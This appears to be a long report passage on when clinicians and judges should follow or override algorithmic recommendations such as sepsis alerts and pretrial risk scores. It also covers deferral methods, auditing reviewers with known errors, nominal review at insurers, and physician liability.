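| Population | Adults whom police in this county have arrested and who are awaiting a decision on release. |
| Exclusions | Sentencing, plea negotiations, the amount of any bail, defendants under 18, and anyone whose criminal record staff cannot obtain in full. |
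| Permitted action | Staff give the judge and both lawyers the two scores, the facts behind them, and the share of released defendants in this county with each score who missed court or were arrested again. The judge may use the scores as evidence of risk. She may not cite a score as a reason for detention unless she also gives a reason that the score does not already count. |
| Who may override, and how | The judge may depart from what the scores suggest in either direction. She gives brief reasons for every decision, whether or not it fits the scores. The defence may correct any fact before she rules, and staff then recalculate the scores. |
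| Triggers for suspension | The presiding judge withdraws a score if the yearly local test finds that it does not separate lower-risk from higher-risk defendants, if defendants from different racial groups with the same score have clearly different outcomes, or if more than 2% of a sample of reports contain a factual error that changes a score. |
| Expiry | Permission ends after 12 months, or earlier if the county changes the scoring rules. |

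## Deciding whether to follow or override in a single case

A scope statement can give a nurse or a judge the right to override a system, but she still has to decide when to use it. Six questions, asked in this order, settle most cases:

1. Is this case within the system's scope?
2. Are the inputs right?
3. Do I know something relevant that the system does not?
4. How strong is that evidence?
5. What would each kind of error cost?
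6. Is the disagreement about facts or about values?

Scope and inputs come first because they are quick to check and may make the other questions unnecessary. If a hospital tested its sepsis model only on adults, a nurse treating a child should go by the usual clinical signs instead of the model's score. If someone typed a pulse of 180 instead of 80, she should correct the entry and wait for the new score. The decision is harder when the patient is within scope, the inputs are right, and she still thinks the system is wrong.

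### Meehl and the broken leg

In 1954, the psychologist Paul Meehl compared clinical prediction, in which an expert considers the facts about a person and forms a judgment, with statistical prediction, in which a formula combines the facts in the same way every time. *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (Kahneman and Klein, 2009) reports that Meehl reviewed about 20 studies of outcomes such as academic success and reoffending, and that the formulas were more accurate in almost every one, even though they used only part of the information the experts had.

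Meehl gave an example in which anyone should override a formula. Suppose the formula gives a 90% chance that a certain professor will go to the cinema tonight, and then you hear that he has just broken his leg. The formula may work well for professors in general, but it leaves out broken legs because they are too rare to have affected the data. Given the broken leg, he almost certainly won't go.

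Later reviews confirmed the general result, but with a smaller margin than Meehl's early studies might suggest. Grove, Zald and colleagues, in *Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (2000), combined studies of human health and behaviour. Formulas were about 10% more accurate on average, but did substantially better in only 33% to 47% of the studies, depending on the analysis. Aegisdottir, Cook and colleagues (2006) reviewed 67 studies of mental health practitioners and found that formulas were 13% more accurate in the most rigorous group. Both reviews compared experts with formulas, so we can learn little from them about experts who see the formula's answer and occasionally depart from it, which is the usual arrangement in hospitals and courts.

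A new fact is a better reason to override a model than a general feeling, partly because people are good at collecting information but less good at combining it, as reviews consistently find according to Kuncel (2013). A nurse who discovers a broken leg has collected a new fact, whereas a physician who reads the same chart as the model and feels that "on balance" the patient is fine has combined the same facts again by a less reliable method than the model's.

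Deciding case by case is less reliable partly because people's judgments are inconsistent. Kahneman and Klein describe a 1970 experiment in which 29 clinicians used personality test results to judge whether patients were psychotic or neurotic. Lewis Goldberg built a formula for each clinician that imitated how that clinician weighed the test's scales. On new cases, the formulas were almost always more accurate than the clinicians they imitated. The formulas used no information that the clinicians lacked, but they gave the same facts the same weight every time.

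Meehl's book also quotes an objection from the psychologist Gordon Allport, who thought it a fallacy to conclude from an 80% reoffending rate among delinquents from broken homes that a particular one has an 80% chance of reoffending. Eric Loomis made much the same complaint about his COMPAS score. Allport was right that the figure leaves out everything else about the person, which is a good reason to look for other facts. But someone who looks and finds nothing useful still has to make a forecast, and across a hundred such delinquents, ignoring the 80% figure will lead to more mistakes than using it.

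### The reply from defenders of expert intuition

Klein spent much of his career studying experts who make good decisions without being able to say how. In one of his examples, nurses in neonatal intensive care could tell that babies were developing life-threatening infections before the blood tests came back positive, but at first they could not explain their judgments. Researchers asked them about particular babies and identified the signs they had been using. Some of these signs had not yet appeared in the medical literature, and a few were the opposite of the signs of infection in adults. A hospital that dismissed every worry a nurse couldn't explain would have ignored some of its best evidence.

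Kahneman was known for studying the errors of intuition, but he and Klein agreed that it should be trusted only when the situation contains reliable signs of what will happen and the person has had enough practice and feedback to learn them. Confidence is a poor sign that either condition is met. As a young man, Kahneman assessed candidates for officer training in the Israeli army and felt sure he could foresee how each would do. He still felt sure after the training school's results showed that the assessments were nearly worthless.

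Feedback can also mislead. Kahneman and Klein retell the story of an early 20th-century physician who often sensed which patients were about to develop typhoid. He checked by feeling their tongues, without washing his hands between patients, and so gave them the disease he had predicted.

An experienced ward nurse probably meets both conditions when she judges whether a patient is getting worse, because she usually sees what happens over the next few hours. A bail judge mostly does not meet them, because she never learns whether the people she detained would have returned to court. Kahneman and Klein cite a review by James Shanteau that lists court judges among the professions in which experienced people perform poorly. The review lists nurses and physicians as both good and poor performers, because they are expert at some of their tasks and not at others. A person's competence, like a system's,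 therefore has to be established for each task.

A hospital could test a nurse's hunches by asking her, before showing the alert, whether she is worried about the patient. After a few hundred cases, it would know how much her answer adds. It should also test how reliable she is when she thinks a patient is well. The neonatal nurses could spot sick babies before tests identified them, but overriding an alert usually depends on recognising that a patient with alarming readings is well, and someone may be good at one and bad at the other.

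### How strong the evidence has to be

In the 2021 test of the first Epic model, about 13% of alerts were correct. Suppose an alert asks the physician to order blood tests for sepsis, and the hospital considers missing a case 19 times as bad as a needless test. If *p* is the chance that the patient has sepsis, the expected cost of not testing is 19*p*, and the expected cost of testing is 1 − *p*. Testing is the better choice when

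19*p* > 1 − *p*, so *p* > 1/20, or 5%.

A 13% chance is well above 5%, so the physician should test even though the alert is probably false. "It's usually a false alarm" is true here but isn't a reason to override. (The calculation assumes that the tests find sepsis if it is there.)

To override, she needs a finding that brings the chance of sepsis below 5%. The strength of a finding is its likelihood ratio, which is how common the finding is among patients with sepsis divided by how common it is among those without. A ratio below 1 makes sepsis less likely. To update the chance, she converts it to odds, multiplies the odds by the ratio, and converts the result back. A chance of 13% is odds of 13 to 87, or about 0.149. A ratio of 0.2 lowers the odds to 0.030, a chance of about 3%, but a ratio of 0.5 lowers them only to 0.075, a chance of about 7%.

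The model had no data on either of these two invented findings. In the first, a patient's pulse and breathing were fast because he had just come back from physiotherapy, and both settled after he rested. In the second, a patient says he feels no worse than yesterday. The table shows what each finding would mean among 1,000 patients with an alert, counting a needless test as 1 unit of harm and a missed case as 19.

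| | Readings settle after rest (ratio 0.2) | Feels no worse (ratio 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with sepsis who have the finding | 13 of 130 | 52 of 130 |
| Patients without sepsis who have the finding | 435 of 870 | 696 of 870 |
| Chance of sepsis, given the finding | 2.9% | 7.0% |
| Cost of testing all of them | 435 | 696 |
| Cost of testing none of them | 247 | 988 |
| Better choice | Override | Follow |

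The break-even ratio is the odds at the threshold divided by the odds after the alert: (1/19) / (13/87) ≈ 0.35. A finding must therefore be almost three times as common among false alarms as among correct alerts to justify skipping the tests. Few vague impressions are likely to be that informative.

The answer also depends on the figure of 19, which is a judgment about how much worse a missed case is than a needless test. If the hospital considered a missed case 49 times as bad, the threshold would be 2%, and even the patient whose readings settled should have the tests. If it considered a missed case 9 times as bad, the threshold would be 10%, and the patient who feels no worse could skip the tests. A physician can't work this out for every alert, and two physicians on the same ward may have quite different ratios in mind. The hospital should choose the ratio in advance and list the findings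 that are strong enough to justify an override.

A finding that seems to justify an override can also be weaker than it looks. Melissa Beebe, a cancer nurse, saw her patient's leukaemia as a reason to doubt a sepsis alert, but leukaemia also makes serious infections more likely. To know how much the diagnosis should count against an alert, the hospital would have to check how many past alerts for patients with leukaemia were correct.

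### Counting a fact twice

Suppose the physician notices that the patient has no fever. She remembers that 30% of patients with sepsis have no fever, compared with 90% of patients without sepsis, which gives a ratio of one-third. (These figures are invented too.) Applying this ratio lowers the chance of sepsis from 13% to just under 5%, so she skips the tests.

Her arithmetic is correct, but the model already had the patient's temperature. For the alert to go off without a fever, his other readings must have been more alarming than usual. Among patients with the same score, the absence of fever may be just as common in those with sepsis as in those without. If so, the ratio is 1, the chance stays at 13%, and he should have the tests. Kahneman and Klein note that people tend to be too confident when their evidence is both weak and repetitive, so she is likely to feel confident in the mistake.

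The physician can avoid most of this by checking the list of the model's inputs before she counts a finding. An input that is wrong or out of date, such as a temperature taken just after the patient drank iced water, can still be a reason to override. She can also look at the score, because the 13% is an average for all alerts, and a patient who barely crossed the threshold is less likely to have sepsis than one far above it.

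### Overrides as a policy

Overrides can do harm overall even when each one seems sensible to the person making it. Suppose a system makes 1,000 decisions between two options and gets 900 right. Staff override 100 of the 1,000 decisions, including 60 that were right.

| | System right | System wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff followed | 840 | 60 | 900 |
| Staff overrode | 60 | 40 | 100 |
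| Total | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |

If a system chooses correctly between two options in 900 of 1,000 cases, and staff override it in 100 cases, 40 of which it got wrong, accuracy falls from 90% to 88%. Staff get 840 decisions right by following the system and 40 by overriding it. They are quite good at noticing the system's errors, since it is wrong in 40% of the cases they override and in fewer than 7% of the others, but most of the recommendations they reject are still correct. If both kinds of error are equally harmful, overrides help only when the system is wrong in more than half of the overridden cases. With three or more options, that proportion must be higher, because staff can reject a wrong answer and choose another wrong one.

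When missing a case of sepsis does more harm than testing a patient unnecessarily, staff need stronger evidence to skip tests for a flagged patient than to order them for an unflagged one. With the 19-to-1 ratio, skipping the tests for 100 flagged patients is worthwhile only if fewer than 5 of them have sepsis, while testing 100 unflagged patients is worthwhile if more than 5 have it. The hospital can therefore let a nurse request tests on a hunch but ask for a specific finding before anyone skips them.

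Asking staff to give a specific fact before they override the system could improve the totals considerably. Suppose that in 30 of the 100 overrides, staff knew a relevant fact that the system lacked, and the system was wrong in 24 of them. In the other 70, staff had only a general impression, and the system was wrong in 16. If the institution allowed only the 30, staff would lose 6 correct decisions and gain 24, for a total of 918 correct decisions. However, people who want to override may learn to type a fact even when it wasn't their reason.

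### The pretrial score

The same questions apply to a pretrial score, but the harm from each error is much harder to settle. Suppose a defendant scores 4 for risk of missing court, in a county where 30% of released people with that score missed a court date. He is an adult awaiting a decision on release, so the case is in scope. The report lists two past failures to appear, but his lawyer shows that he was in another county's jail on one of those dates. Staff should correct the record and recalculate the score before the judge considers anything else.

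Suppose the score is still 4, but the defendant's sister has offered to drive him to court. The PSA's nine facts don't include such an offer. Nobody has measured how much it helps, but if it halved the odds of his missing court, the chance would fall from 30% to about 18%. The judge also finds his manner evasive. She should give that little weight, because she has had almost no reliable feedback on what an evasive manner predicts.

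Whether an 18% or 30% risk of missing court is enough to detain him depends on how bad it is to release someone who then misses court, compared with jailing someone who would have come. If detention would certainly get him to court, detaining him at 30% makes sense only if the missed court date is more than 2.3 times as bad as the unnecessary detention (70 divided by 30). At 18%, it has to be more than 4.6 times as bad. Many people would say that several weeks in a cell is worse than a missed court date, and on that view neither risk justifies detaining him. A text-message reminder, which this comparison leaves out, might also prevent much of the risk while burdening him very little.

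A patient bears the consequences of both a needless blood test and a missed infection, and can often say which worries him more. In court, needless detention harms the defendant, while most of the harm from a missed court date falls on the court, witnesses and victims. Weighing these harms is a moral and legal choice, and the judge may not make it entirely by her own values. New Jersey's "reasonably assure" test, for example, limits her choice without specifying a percentage.

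The judge should therefore be clear about what she disagrees with. If she thinks 30% is too high for this defendant, she should name the fact that makes him different, and later outcomes can show whether facts like that matter. If she accepts the 30% but thinks it doesn't justify jail, she should say so instead of citing the sister's car. Otherwise, officials will keep trying to improve the forecast when the judges actually object to the county's matrix.

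### Getting another opinion

When a physician and a system disagree and the six questions don't settle it, a third opinion may help. The philosophers Hendrik Kempt and Saskia Nagel proposed a "rule of disagreement" in 2022, under which the AI gives the second opinion and another physician looks at the case only if the AI disagrees with the physician in charge. This saves most of the cost of having a second physician examine everyone.

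Suppose a second physician decides the cases in which the first physician and the AI disagree. In 1,000 two-way decisions, the first physician is right in 800 and the AI in 850, with unrelated errors. They agree in 710 cases and are both right in 680 of those. In the other 290, the AI is right in 170 and the first physician in 120. If the second physician picks the correct answer in three-quarters of the disagreements, the total is about 898 correct decisions, which is better than either alone. If the second physician does no better than a coin toss, the total is 825, which is worse than using the AI's answer every time. To beat the AI alone, the second physician has to be right in at least 59% of the disagreements, which are likely to be harder than ordinary cases.

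The rule also does not catch the 30 cases in which the physician and the AI make the same mistake. There would be more of these if the physician saw the AI's answer before forming her own, because she would sometimes adopt its errors. She should record her view first, and the second physician should not know which opinion came from the software.

Breast screening has used a similar procedure for years without AI. In many programmes, a third reader or a panel decides when the two radiologists disagree. Software can replace one of the two readers, but the hospital then has to check how many extra cases go to the third reader or panel. A hospital can also use second reviews only to catch the more harmful kind of error. *A Breast Vision Pathology Foundation Model for Real-world Clinical Utility* (2026) tests AI-assisted second review of tumour samples that a pathologist had called negative for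 certain biological markers, to find positives that the first reading missed.

The patient may be able to resolve the disagreement faster than another expert could. *What Are Humans Doing in the Loop?*, an article on medical ethics, argues that patients should help interpret a system's output as well as state their preferences. This is good advice when a missing fact is causing the disagreement. A patient can say that he has had the rash for years, which neither the second physician nor the software would know unless someone had asked him.

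Resolving a disagreement with an AI system should not delay urgent action. If a nurse disagrees with a sepsis alert, someone should draw blood for testing in the meantime, because waiting could do far more harm than an unnecessary test. A defendant may have to stay in jail during a delay, so a court that wants a second opinion should get it within hours.

### Systems that hand over uncertain cases

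A system can also escalate a case before anyone has to disagree with it. The simplest method is to have the system estimate its own uncertainty and refer the least certain cases to a person. *Monte Carlo Dropout Uncertainty and Entropy-Thresholded Selective Prediction* (2026) tested this on brain scans for tumours. The method runs each scan through the model repeatedly with random parts of the network switched off, and flags uncertain predictions for human review. Referring the most uncertain 5% of scans raised the models' accuracy on the rest from about 96% to 98%.

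The model that was 96.2% accurate before handing over any scans made 38 errors per 1,000 scans, and about 19 of them, or half, were among the 50 scans it handed over. The model had been right about the other 31, so the handover improves overall accuracy only if radiologists get more than 31 of those 50 difficult scans right. The accuracy figure for the remaining 950 scans doesn't measure how well radiologists do on those 50.

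In an approach called learning to defer, engineers train a second model, the router, on examples of where people and the first model each go wrong. The router then sends each case to whichever it predicts is more likely to be right. If a scan is difficult for the first model but even more difficult for radiologists, the router may leave it with the model.

Most tests of learning to defer have used simulated human answers. *Learning to Defer with Guidance on Real World Medical Data* (Sun, Strong and Noble, 2026) used real radiologists' readings of 324 chest X-rays for 14 conditions. Its router had three options: let the AI answer, ask a radiologist, or ask a radiologist who could also see the AI's output. The third option matters because AI advice helps radiologists in some cases and misleads them in others. With all three options, accuracy reached 97.5%, and the router sent 38% of cases to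 radiologists. Radiologists who always saw the AI's output reached 92.3%, and the AI alone reached 92.0%. The standard version of learning to defer, which can't show radiologists the AI's output, did no better than the AI alone.

These results are encouraging, but the experiment was far from a clinical test. Sun and colleagues had to pool the readings of several radiologists into one, which hides how much individuals differ. They repeated the experiment on two larger collections of X-rays with similar results, but there they simulated both the AI's answers and the radiologists' AI-assisted readings. A simpler policy might work nearly as well, because the router was just as accurate when it was given only the condition in question and not the X-ray. A hospital that found the same pattern could write a list, readable by everyone, of which conditions go to the AI and which go to its radiologists.

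*Is Uncertainty Quantification a Viable Alternative to Learned Deferral?* (Wundram and Baumgartner, 2025) compared two versions of learned deferral with five measures of uncertainty on about 100,000 photographs of the eye, roughly 3% of which showed glaucoma. Learned deferral worked when it handed over few cases, but its choices got worse above about 15% of cases in one version and 40% in the other. One version had learned to hand over mostly patients with glaucoma, whether or not it would have diagnosed them correctly. Small changes in the penalty for a handover caused large changes in how many cases the system handed over.

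Several of the simpler uncertainty measures did better, but with the method that worked on the brain scans, accuracy here fell as the model handed over more cases. A hospital therefore has to test a method on its own task before choosing it. When Wundram and Baumgartner tried photographs from a different camera, none of the models was accurate enough to make testing the handovers worthwhile. Software that can identify difficult cases on familiar equipment may still fail when the equipment changes, so the hospital has to check whether new equipment is within the system's scope instead of relying on the system to detect the change.

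A hospital also has to decide how certain a system must be before staff rely on its answer. In the breast pathology study, researchers chose cutoffs on past cases, fixed them, and then ran the system silently on new patients. The system ruled out cancer in 70.1% of the samples that pathologists assess during an operation, and 97.3% of those rulings were correct. The study calls these exclusions safe, but 27 in every 1,000 were wrong. At that error rate, skipping the pathologist is worthwhile only if missing a cancer is less than 36 times as bad as an unnecessary examination of a sample. Many surgeons would put the ratio far higher, even if a later examination would catch most of the missed cancers.

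Courts would have more trouble training such a system, because a router has to learn from known outcomes and detention hides them.

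## Checking and enforcing the limits

A hospital can give physicians the right to override a system, and good rules for doing so, without knowing whether they exercise any judgment. To find out, the hospital needs records made at the time of each decision and a test of how well staff review the system's output. Staff and managers also need a reason to care about the result.

### What to record

Insurers show how little a typical record can prove. Knight, in *Where the human-AI workflow in health care breaks down*, describes review queues at large American health insurers, where staff look closely at complex cases, approve the rest in batches, and leave behind a name and a time. If a patient challenges a denial, most insurers can show that someone looked at it. Far fewer can show the data, rules and recommendation as they stood that day. (CureIS Healthcare, which sells data services to insurers,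 produced the article and gains if they worry about this.)

A fuller record would contain these items:

| Item | What it helps to establish later |
|---|---|
| Software version and alert threshold | Whether this was the system that the hospital had tested |
| Inputs as they stood at that moment | Whether a wrong or missing value caused the output |
| The output, as the screen displayed it | What the person knew when deciding |
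| The person's own judgment before seeing the output | Whether the output changed the decision |
| The final decision and who made it | Who answers for it |
| Time spent, and which parts of the file the person opened | Whether the person could have checked anything |
| Reasons | Whether the person relied on something the system had not already counted |

The hospital has to store the inputs and output when the model runs, because it can't reliably reconstruct them later. A sepsis model may recalculate its score every 15 minutes, and staff correct the chart afterwards. Rerunning the model on the corrected chart could produce a different score from the one the nurse saw.

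The most informative item to record is the person's own judgment before seeing the AI's recommendation. Without it, nobody can tell whether a physician who followed the recommendation had already reached the same view. Because deciding first has its own drawbacks, a hospital might ask physicians to do so in only one case in twenty.

The time a reviewer spends on a file helps show whether she read it mainly when that time is very short. If she approves a four-page file in two seconds, she hasn't read it, but twenty minutes may mean that the screen stayed open during a phone call.

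The EU's AI Act requires hospitals to keep a system's logs for at least six months, which is too short for many disputes. In California, for example, patients may have up to three years after an injury to sue. But if hospitals keep records longer, physicians who expect a lawyer to read their first impressions may make them vague. Judges also have good reason to keep their deliberations private. A court could seal its judges' provisional rulings and use them only to study patterns across many cases, but then the rulings wouldn't help an individual defendant.

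### Who should have to give reasons

New Jersey judges must explain a release order that departs from the recommendation, but not one that follows it. The Federation of State Medical Boards, which represents the bodies that license American physicians, emphasises human accountability and makes a similar distinction in its guidance (FSMB 2024). It advises physicians to document their reasons for departing from an AI recommendation, and to be prepared to give a rationale for following one.

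When people must explain only their departures from a tool's recommendations, agreeing takes less work than disagreeing. Suppose a judge hears 30 cases in a day, disagrees with the recommendation in 10, and needs four minutes to write each explanation. Disagreeing in all 10 would take her 40 minutes of writing. If her doubts are slight in 6 of them, she may follow the recommendation in those 6. The court's records would then show 26 agreements instead of 20, and officials may take this as evidence that the tool is good.

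How much a required explanation deters people from overriding a recommendation depends on how much work the explanation takes. Kentucky judges had to give a reason for requiring money bail against a recommendation, but they overrode recommendations so often that the release rate barely rose.

It would be better to require reasons whenever a decision could seriously hurt someone, whether or not it matches the system's advice, than to require them only for overrides. A physician would explain why she skipped tests for a patient with alarming readings, and a judge would explain every detention. There is a reasonable case for the narrower duty, because most overrides of an accurate system are mistakes and having to name a specific fact may prevent some of them. But following a bad recommendation can do just as much harm.

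Requiring full reasons for every decision would produce a lot of copied paragraphs. Instead, the software could ask for a full explanation in 5% of cases, chosen at random just after the decision. If each explanation took ten minutes, 1,000 decisions would require about 8 hours of writing instead of 167, and agreeing with the software would save no time. The weakness is that people would be justifying a choice they had already made.

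### Why an override rate proves little

The override rate is the easiest figure to collect, but it doesn't show whether the overrides were right. Suppose two reviewers each see 1,000 recommendations, 100 of them wrong, and each override 100, for an override rate of 10%. One rejects 80 wrong recommendations and 20 right ones. The other rejects 10 wrong ones and 90 right ones, the result she could expect from choosing at random.

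A low override rate can mean that staff are careless or that the system is rarely wrong. A system that errs in 2% of cases should have few overrides. A hospital that knows the system's error rate can calculate the largest share of errors that staff could be catching by dividing the override rate by the error rate. If the system errs in 10% of cases and staff override it in 2%, they catch at most a fifth of its errors.

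A sudden change in the override rate is also worth investigating. If overrides on a ward fall from 12% to 3% in the month after the hospital cuts staff, the reason is probably that staff have less time to check the software's recommendations, not that the software has improved. But managers shouldn't set a target for the rate, because staff can meet it by overriding good recommendations or accepting bad ones.

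### Auditing reviewers with known errors

A more direct test is to give reviewers recommendations that the hospital knows are wrong. The test requires closed cases with well-established correct answers, and a copy of the software disconnected from live records, so that nobody can act on a planted error.

The hospital should choose 50 cases in which the system really made a mistake, since invented mistakes may be easier to spot. It should mix them with 450 cases in which the system was right, because people become suspicious when half the cases contain errors. At three minutes a case, the set takes 25 hours, which the reviewer could spread over several months.

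If a reviewer rejects 20 of 50 wrong recommendations in a test, her catch rate is 40%. With so few cases, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 28% to 54%. If the system errs in 10% of real cases, at a 40% catch rate she would miss about 60 errors in every 1,000 cases, or 6%. Across the confidence interval, that share ranges from about 4.6% to 7.2%.

If she also rejects 18 of the 450 correct recommendations, or 4%, and replaces them with wrong answers, the review introduces new errors. At that rate, for every 1,000 recommendations, she would turn 36 of the 900 correct ones into wrong decisions. The total would be 96 wrong decisions, compared with 100 without review, so her review would be genuine but would hardly improve accuracy.

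If a staff member misses errors in an AI system's recommendations on 50 cases, the hospital can look for the reason by giving the same cases to similar staff without the recommendations. If they get 45 right, the system's advice is probably misleading her, and she might do better if she had to decide before seeing it. If they get only 22 right, the task is too hard for the staff, and asking them to be more careful won't help much.

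Fifty wrong recommendations are too few to rank individual reviewers. A colleague who catches 27 has an interval of about 40% to 67%, which overlaps with the first reviewer's. Narrowing the interval to plus or minus five percentage points would take about 370 wrong recommendations. Reviewers who know they are being tested may also try harder than usual, so the test probably overstates the share of errors they normally catch.

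Airports avoid this last problem by projecting images of fictional weapons onto X-rays of real luggage. A screener who reports one learns immediately that it was a test. Doing the same with live patients would be dangerous, because a planted dose could reach someone if the software failed to remove it. British breast screening uses a safer method, in which radiologists regularly read sets of test mammograms with known results.

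A court can test whether a judge notices mistakes by planting errors of fact. It could give her the file of a closed case in which one missed court date belongs to another person, or a case summary that leaves out a witness. Planting a wrong decision to detain someone wouldn't work, because judges disagree about which decisions are wrong. A central body such as the English judiciary's steering group could run the tests, so that judges aren't tested by their own court's managers.

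Audits of the software are still necessary. In June 2026, the AMA adopted a policy of seeking regular audits of the AI tools that insurers use to review care, and extra audits after significant changes to the model, its training data or clinical guidelines. An insurer could pass those audits even if its reviewers approve everything the software recommends.

### Nominal review at insurers

According to a June 2026 Lancet article that Knight cites, having a human in the loop often gives symbolic reassurance instead of real protection. The best-documented allegations of this involve insurers.

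In March 2023, ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported on a Cigna system called PxDx, which flags claims when the treatment doesn't match a list of acceptable diagnoses. Company physicians then signed the denials in batches. According to internal documents, they denied more than 300,000 claims in two months of 2022 and spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each. The total was about 100 hours, compared with 15,000 hours if they had spent three minutes per claim.

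Cigna called the reporting biased and incomplete. It said that PxDx was simple sorting software, not AI, and that patients had already received the treatment. But an unpaid claim can still leave the patient with the bill, and using older technology doesn't excuse signing a denial without reading it. Patients sued in California, and in March 2025 a federal judge dismissed some of their claims and let others proceed.

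The other well-known case involves UnitedHealth and nH Predict, a tool that estimates how long a patient will need nursing home care after leaving hospital. A lawsuit filed in Minnesota in November 2023 alleges that the company used the tool to override physicians' judgments and cut off care. STAT reported the same year that managers had told staff to keep patients' stays within 1% of the predicted length. UnitedHealth says the tool is a guide and does not make coverage decisions, but if STAT's account is right, employees had little freedom to depart from it.

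The plaintiffs also allege that only about 0.2% of patients appeal, and that those who do win more than 90% of the time. The 90% figure can't be used as the tool's error rate, because patients with strong cases are more likely to appeal. The low appeal rate is more troubling, because if it is correct, appeals can fix hardly any of the mistakes.

In February 2025, the judge dismissed most of the claims against UnitedHealth because federal Medicare law displaced them, but let the claims for breach of contract and bad faith proceed. The contract claim relies on statements to members in policy documents that physicians and other clinical staff would make the decisions. An organisation that promises human decisions may therefore have to honour that promise even if no AI law applies. The 2025 rulings decided only whether the complaints against the two insurers could go forward, not whether the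 insurers' reviews were nominal.

New laws may not prevent physicians from signing coverage denials after 1.2 seconds of review. KFF's *Rules Governing Human Oversight of AI in Health Care* (2026) reports that eight states enacted laws in 2026 that limit insurers' ability to rely solely on AI to deny or reduce coverage. An insurer could argue that it does not rely solely on AI if a physician signs every denial.

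In April 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ruled in a case about drivers whose accounts Uber had closed for alleged fraud. Uber said that its staff had reviewed the software's findings. The court held that Uber had not shown this review to be much more than a symbolic act, partly because Uber had provided no evidence of the reviewers' qualifications and nobody had spoken to the drivers. Under that approach, a company that keeps no proper record of its reviews is likely to lose a similar case.

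### How liability affects physicians' choices

The risk of a lawsuit can influence a physician even if nobody audits her. In the United States, a patient who sues for malpractice generally must show that the physician fell below the standard of care and that this caused an injury. Nicholson Price, Sara Gerke and Glenn Cohen applied these requirements to AI advice in *Potential Liability for Physicians Using Artificial Intelligence* (2019). The table gives the likely legal result if the patient is harmed.

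| The AI recommends | The physician | Likely to be liable? |
|---|---|---|
| Standard care | Follows it | No |
| Standard care | Rejects it and gives unusual care | Yes |
| Unusual care | Follows it | Yes |
| Unusual care | Rejects it and gives standard care | No |

Liability depends only on whether the physician gave standard care, even if the AI's unusual recommendation would have saved the patient. She is therefore legally safest using AI to confirm what she already planned. That wastes much of AI's value, because a more accurate system helps patients mainly by changing decisions. Price and his colleagues also expected the standard of care to change, so that ignoring a system could become negligent once most good physicians consult one.

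Jurors may not reason this way. In *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (2021), Kevin Tobia, Aileen Nielsen and Alexander Stremitzer showed each of 2,000 American adults one of four scenarios matching the rows of the table. Participants judged physicians less harshly for accepting the AI's advice to give standard care than for rejecting it. But they were not similarly lenient toward physicians who rejected advice to give unusual care and gave standard care instead. The researchers concluded that malpractice law was unlikely to discourage the use of AI and might encourage it.

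In *Randomized Study of the Impact of AI on Perceived Legal Liability for Radiologists*, Michael Bernstein and colleagues (2025) asked 1,334 American adults to judge a radiologist who had missed a brain bleed or lung cancer. The table shows the share who sided with the patient.

| | Brain bleed | Lung cancer |
|---|---|---|
| Radiologist used no AI | 56.3% | 65.2% |
| AI also missed the problem | 50.0% | 63.5% |
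| AI had flagged the problem | 72.9% | 78.7% |
| AI had flagged it, and participants learned how often its flags are wrong | 48.8% | 73.1% |

Rejecting a correct flag considerably increased the blame placed on the radiologist, while having the AI agree with her did not clearly protect her. A radiologist who knows this has a reason to follow every flag, even ones she thinks are false, which may lead to needless scans and biopsies. Information about false flags largely removed the extra blame in the brain bleed case, but the smaller drop in the cancer case could be due to chance. A hospital that tests its system locally therefore also produces evidence that could help its physicians defend a reasonable override.

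Participants read short scenarios alone, whereas a real jury hears experts from both sides and deliberates. Many malpractice claims also settle before trial. The results are therefore better evidence of what a physician has reason to fear than of what a court would decide.

### Protecting physicians who reject AI advice

In the AMA (2026) survey, clear liability frameworks ranked highest among the regulatory actions that physicians thought would build trust in AI. *AMA lays out who should be liable when clinical AI harms patients* (Bruce, 2026) describes an AMA framework that divides responsibility among physicians, developers and health systems. The framework also targets vendors' indemnification clauses, which can require a hospital to cover the vendor's losses if a patient sues.

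On 9 November 2026, the House of Delegates of the American Medical Association (AMA) adopted a policy to press for legal protection for physicians who avoid an AI tool or reject its advice, according to NewsBreak. The policy also holds that if a defective product harms a patient, the vendor, manufacturer or distributor should be liable instead of the physician. The AMA had already opposed making AI use a condition of licensure or payment, HealthExec reports.

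The first part of the policy would counter the pressure that Bernstein and colleagues found. A physician with good evidence that a flag is false should be able to act on that evidence without worrying about how her decision will look in court.

Patients have a strong objection to a broad shield. If a physician carelessly ignores a correct warning and her patient dies, the shield would stop the family from suing her, and they could not sue the vendor because the product worked. Such mistakes are not rare, since inappropriate overrides preceded more than half of the injuries in the intensive-care study of drug alerts. A broad shield would also reverse the bias instead of removing it, by making it legally safer to reject advice than to follow it.

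A narrower law could protect physicians who record a specific clinical reason when they override the AI, and leave other overrides to ordinary negligence law. It would encourage good record-keeping, although a busy physician with a sound reason might lose protection because she hadn't recorded it.

Vendors can object that they don't control how hospitals use their products. The hospital chooses the alert threshold, decides who receives the alerts, and may skip local tuning. A vendor that is liable for missed cases but not for false alarms also has a reason to flag almost every patient, which would make alert fatigue worse. In June 2025, Senator Cynthia Lummis introduced the RISE Act, a bill that would have given AI developers immunity from some lawsuits over professionals' use of their products if the developers published enough information about those products.

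The vendors' argument is persuasive when a threshold was badly chosen, but not when there was a hidden defect that only the vendor could have found. The AMA's own October framework ties accountability to control and knowledge of the risks, so it would sensibly treat the two cases differently. It would also hold the physician responsible for a careless refusal.

Medical boards have not settled these questions either. On 12 November, the AMA and FSMB released the proceedings of a joint forum, which set out priorities for modernising oversight, addressing liability and preparing the workforce (AMA and FSMB, 2026). A separate FSMB group is drafting recommendations on AI systems that diagnose or prescribe with little or no direct physician supervision. KFF notes that the recommendations will not be binding even after the federation adopts them, although state boards and legislators could use them.

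### Appeal, disclosure and discipline in court

Appeals work well against errors visible in the text of a ruling. In *Shahid v. Esaam* (2025), the Georgia Court of Appeals threw out an order in a divorce case because it relied on two nonexistent cases. The trial judge had apparently taken them from a draft by the husband's lawyer, whom the appeals court fined $2,500. The court suspected AI but did not need to prove it, because relying on fake cases is enough to overturn an order, whatever their source.

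Software's influence on a judge's reasoning is harder to show. In 2024, Colombia's Constitutional Court reviewed a ruling in which a judge had quoted ChatGPT's answers about an autistic child's right to treatment. The court found no breach of due process because the judge had consulted ChatGPT after reaching his decision. The court could examine the question only because he had disclosed in the ruling that he used ChatGPT.

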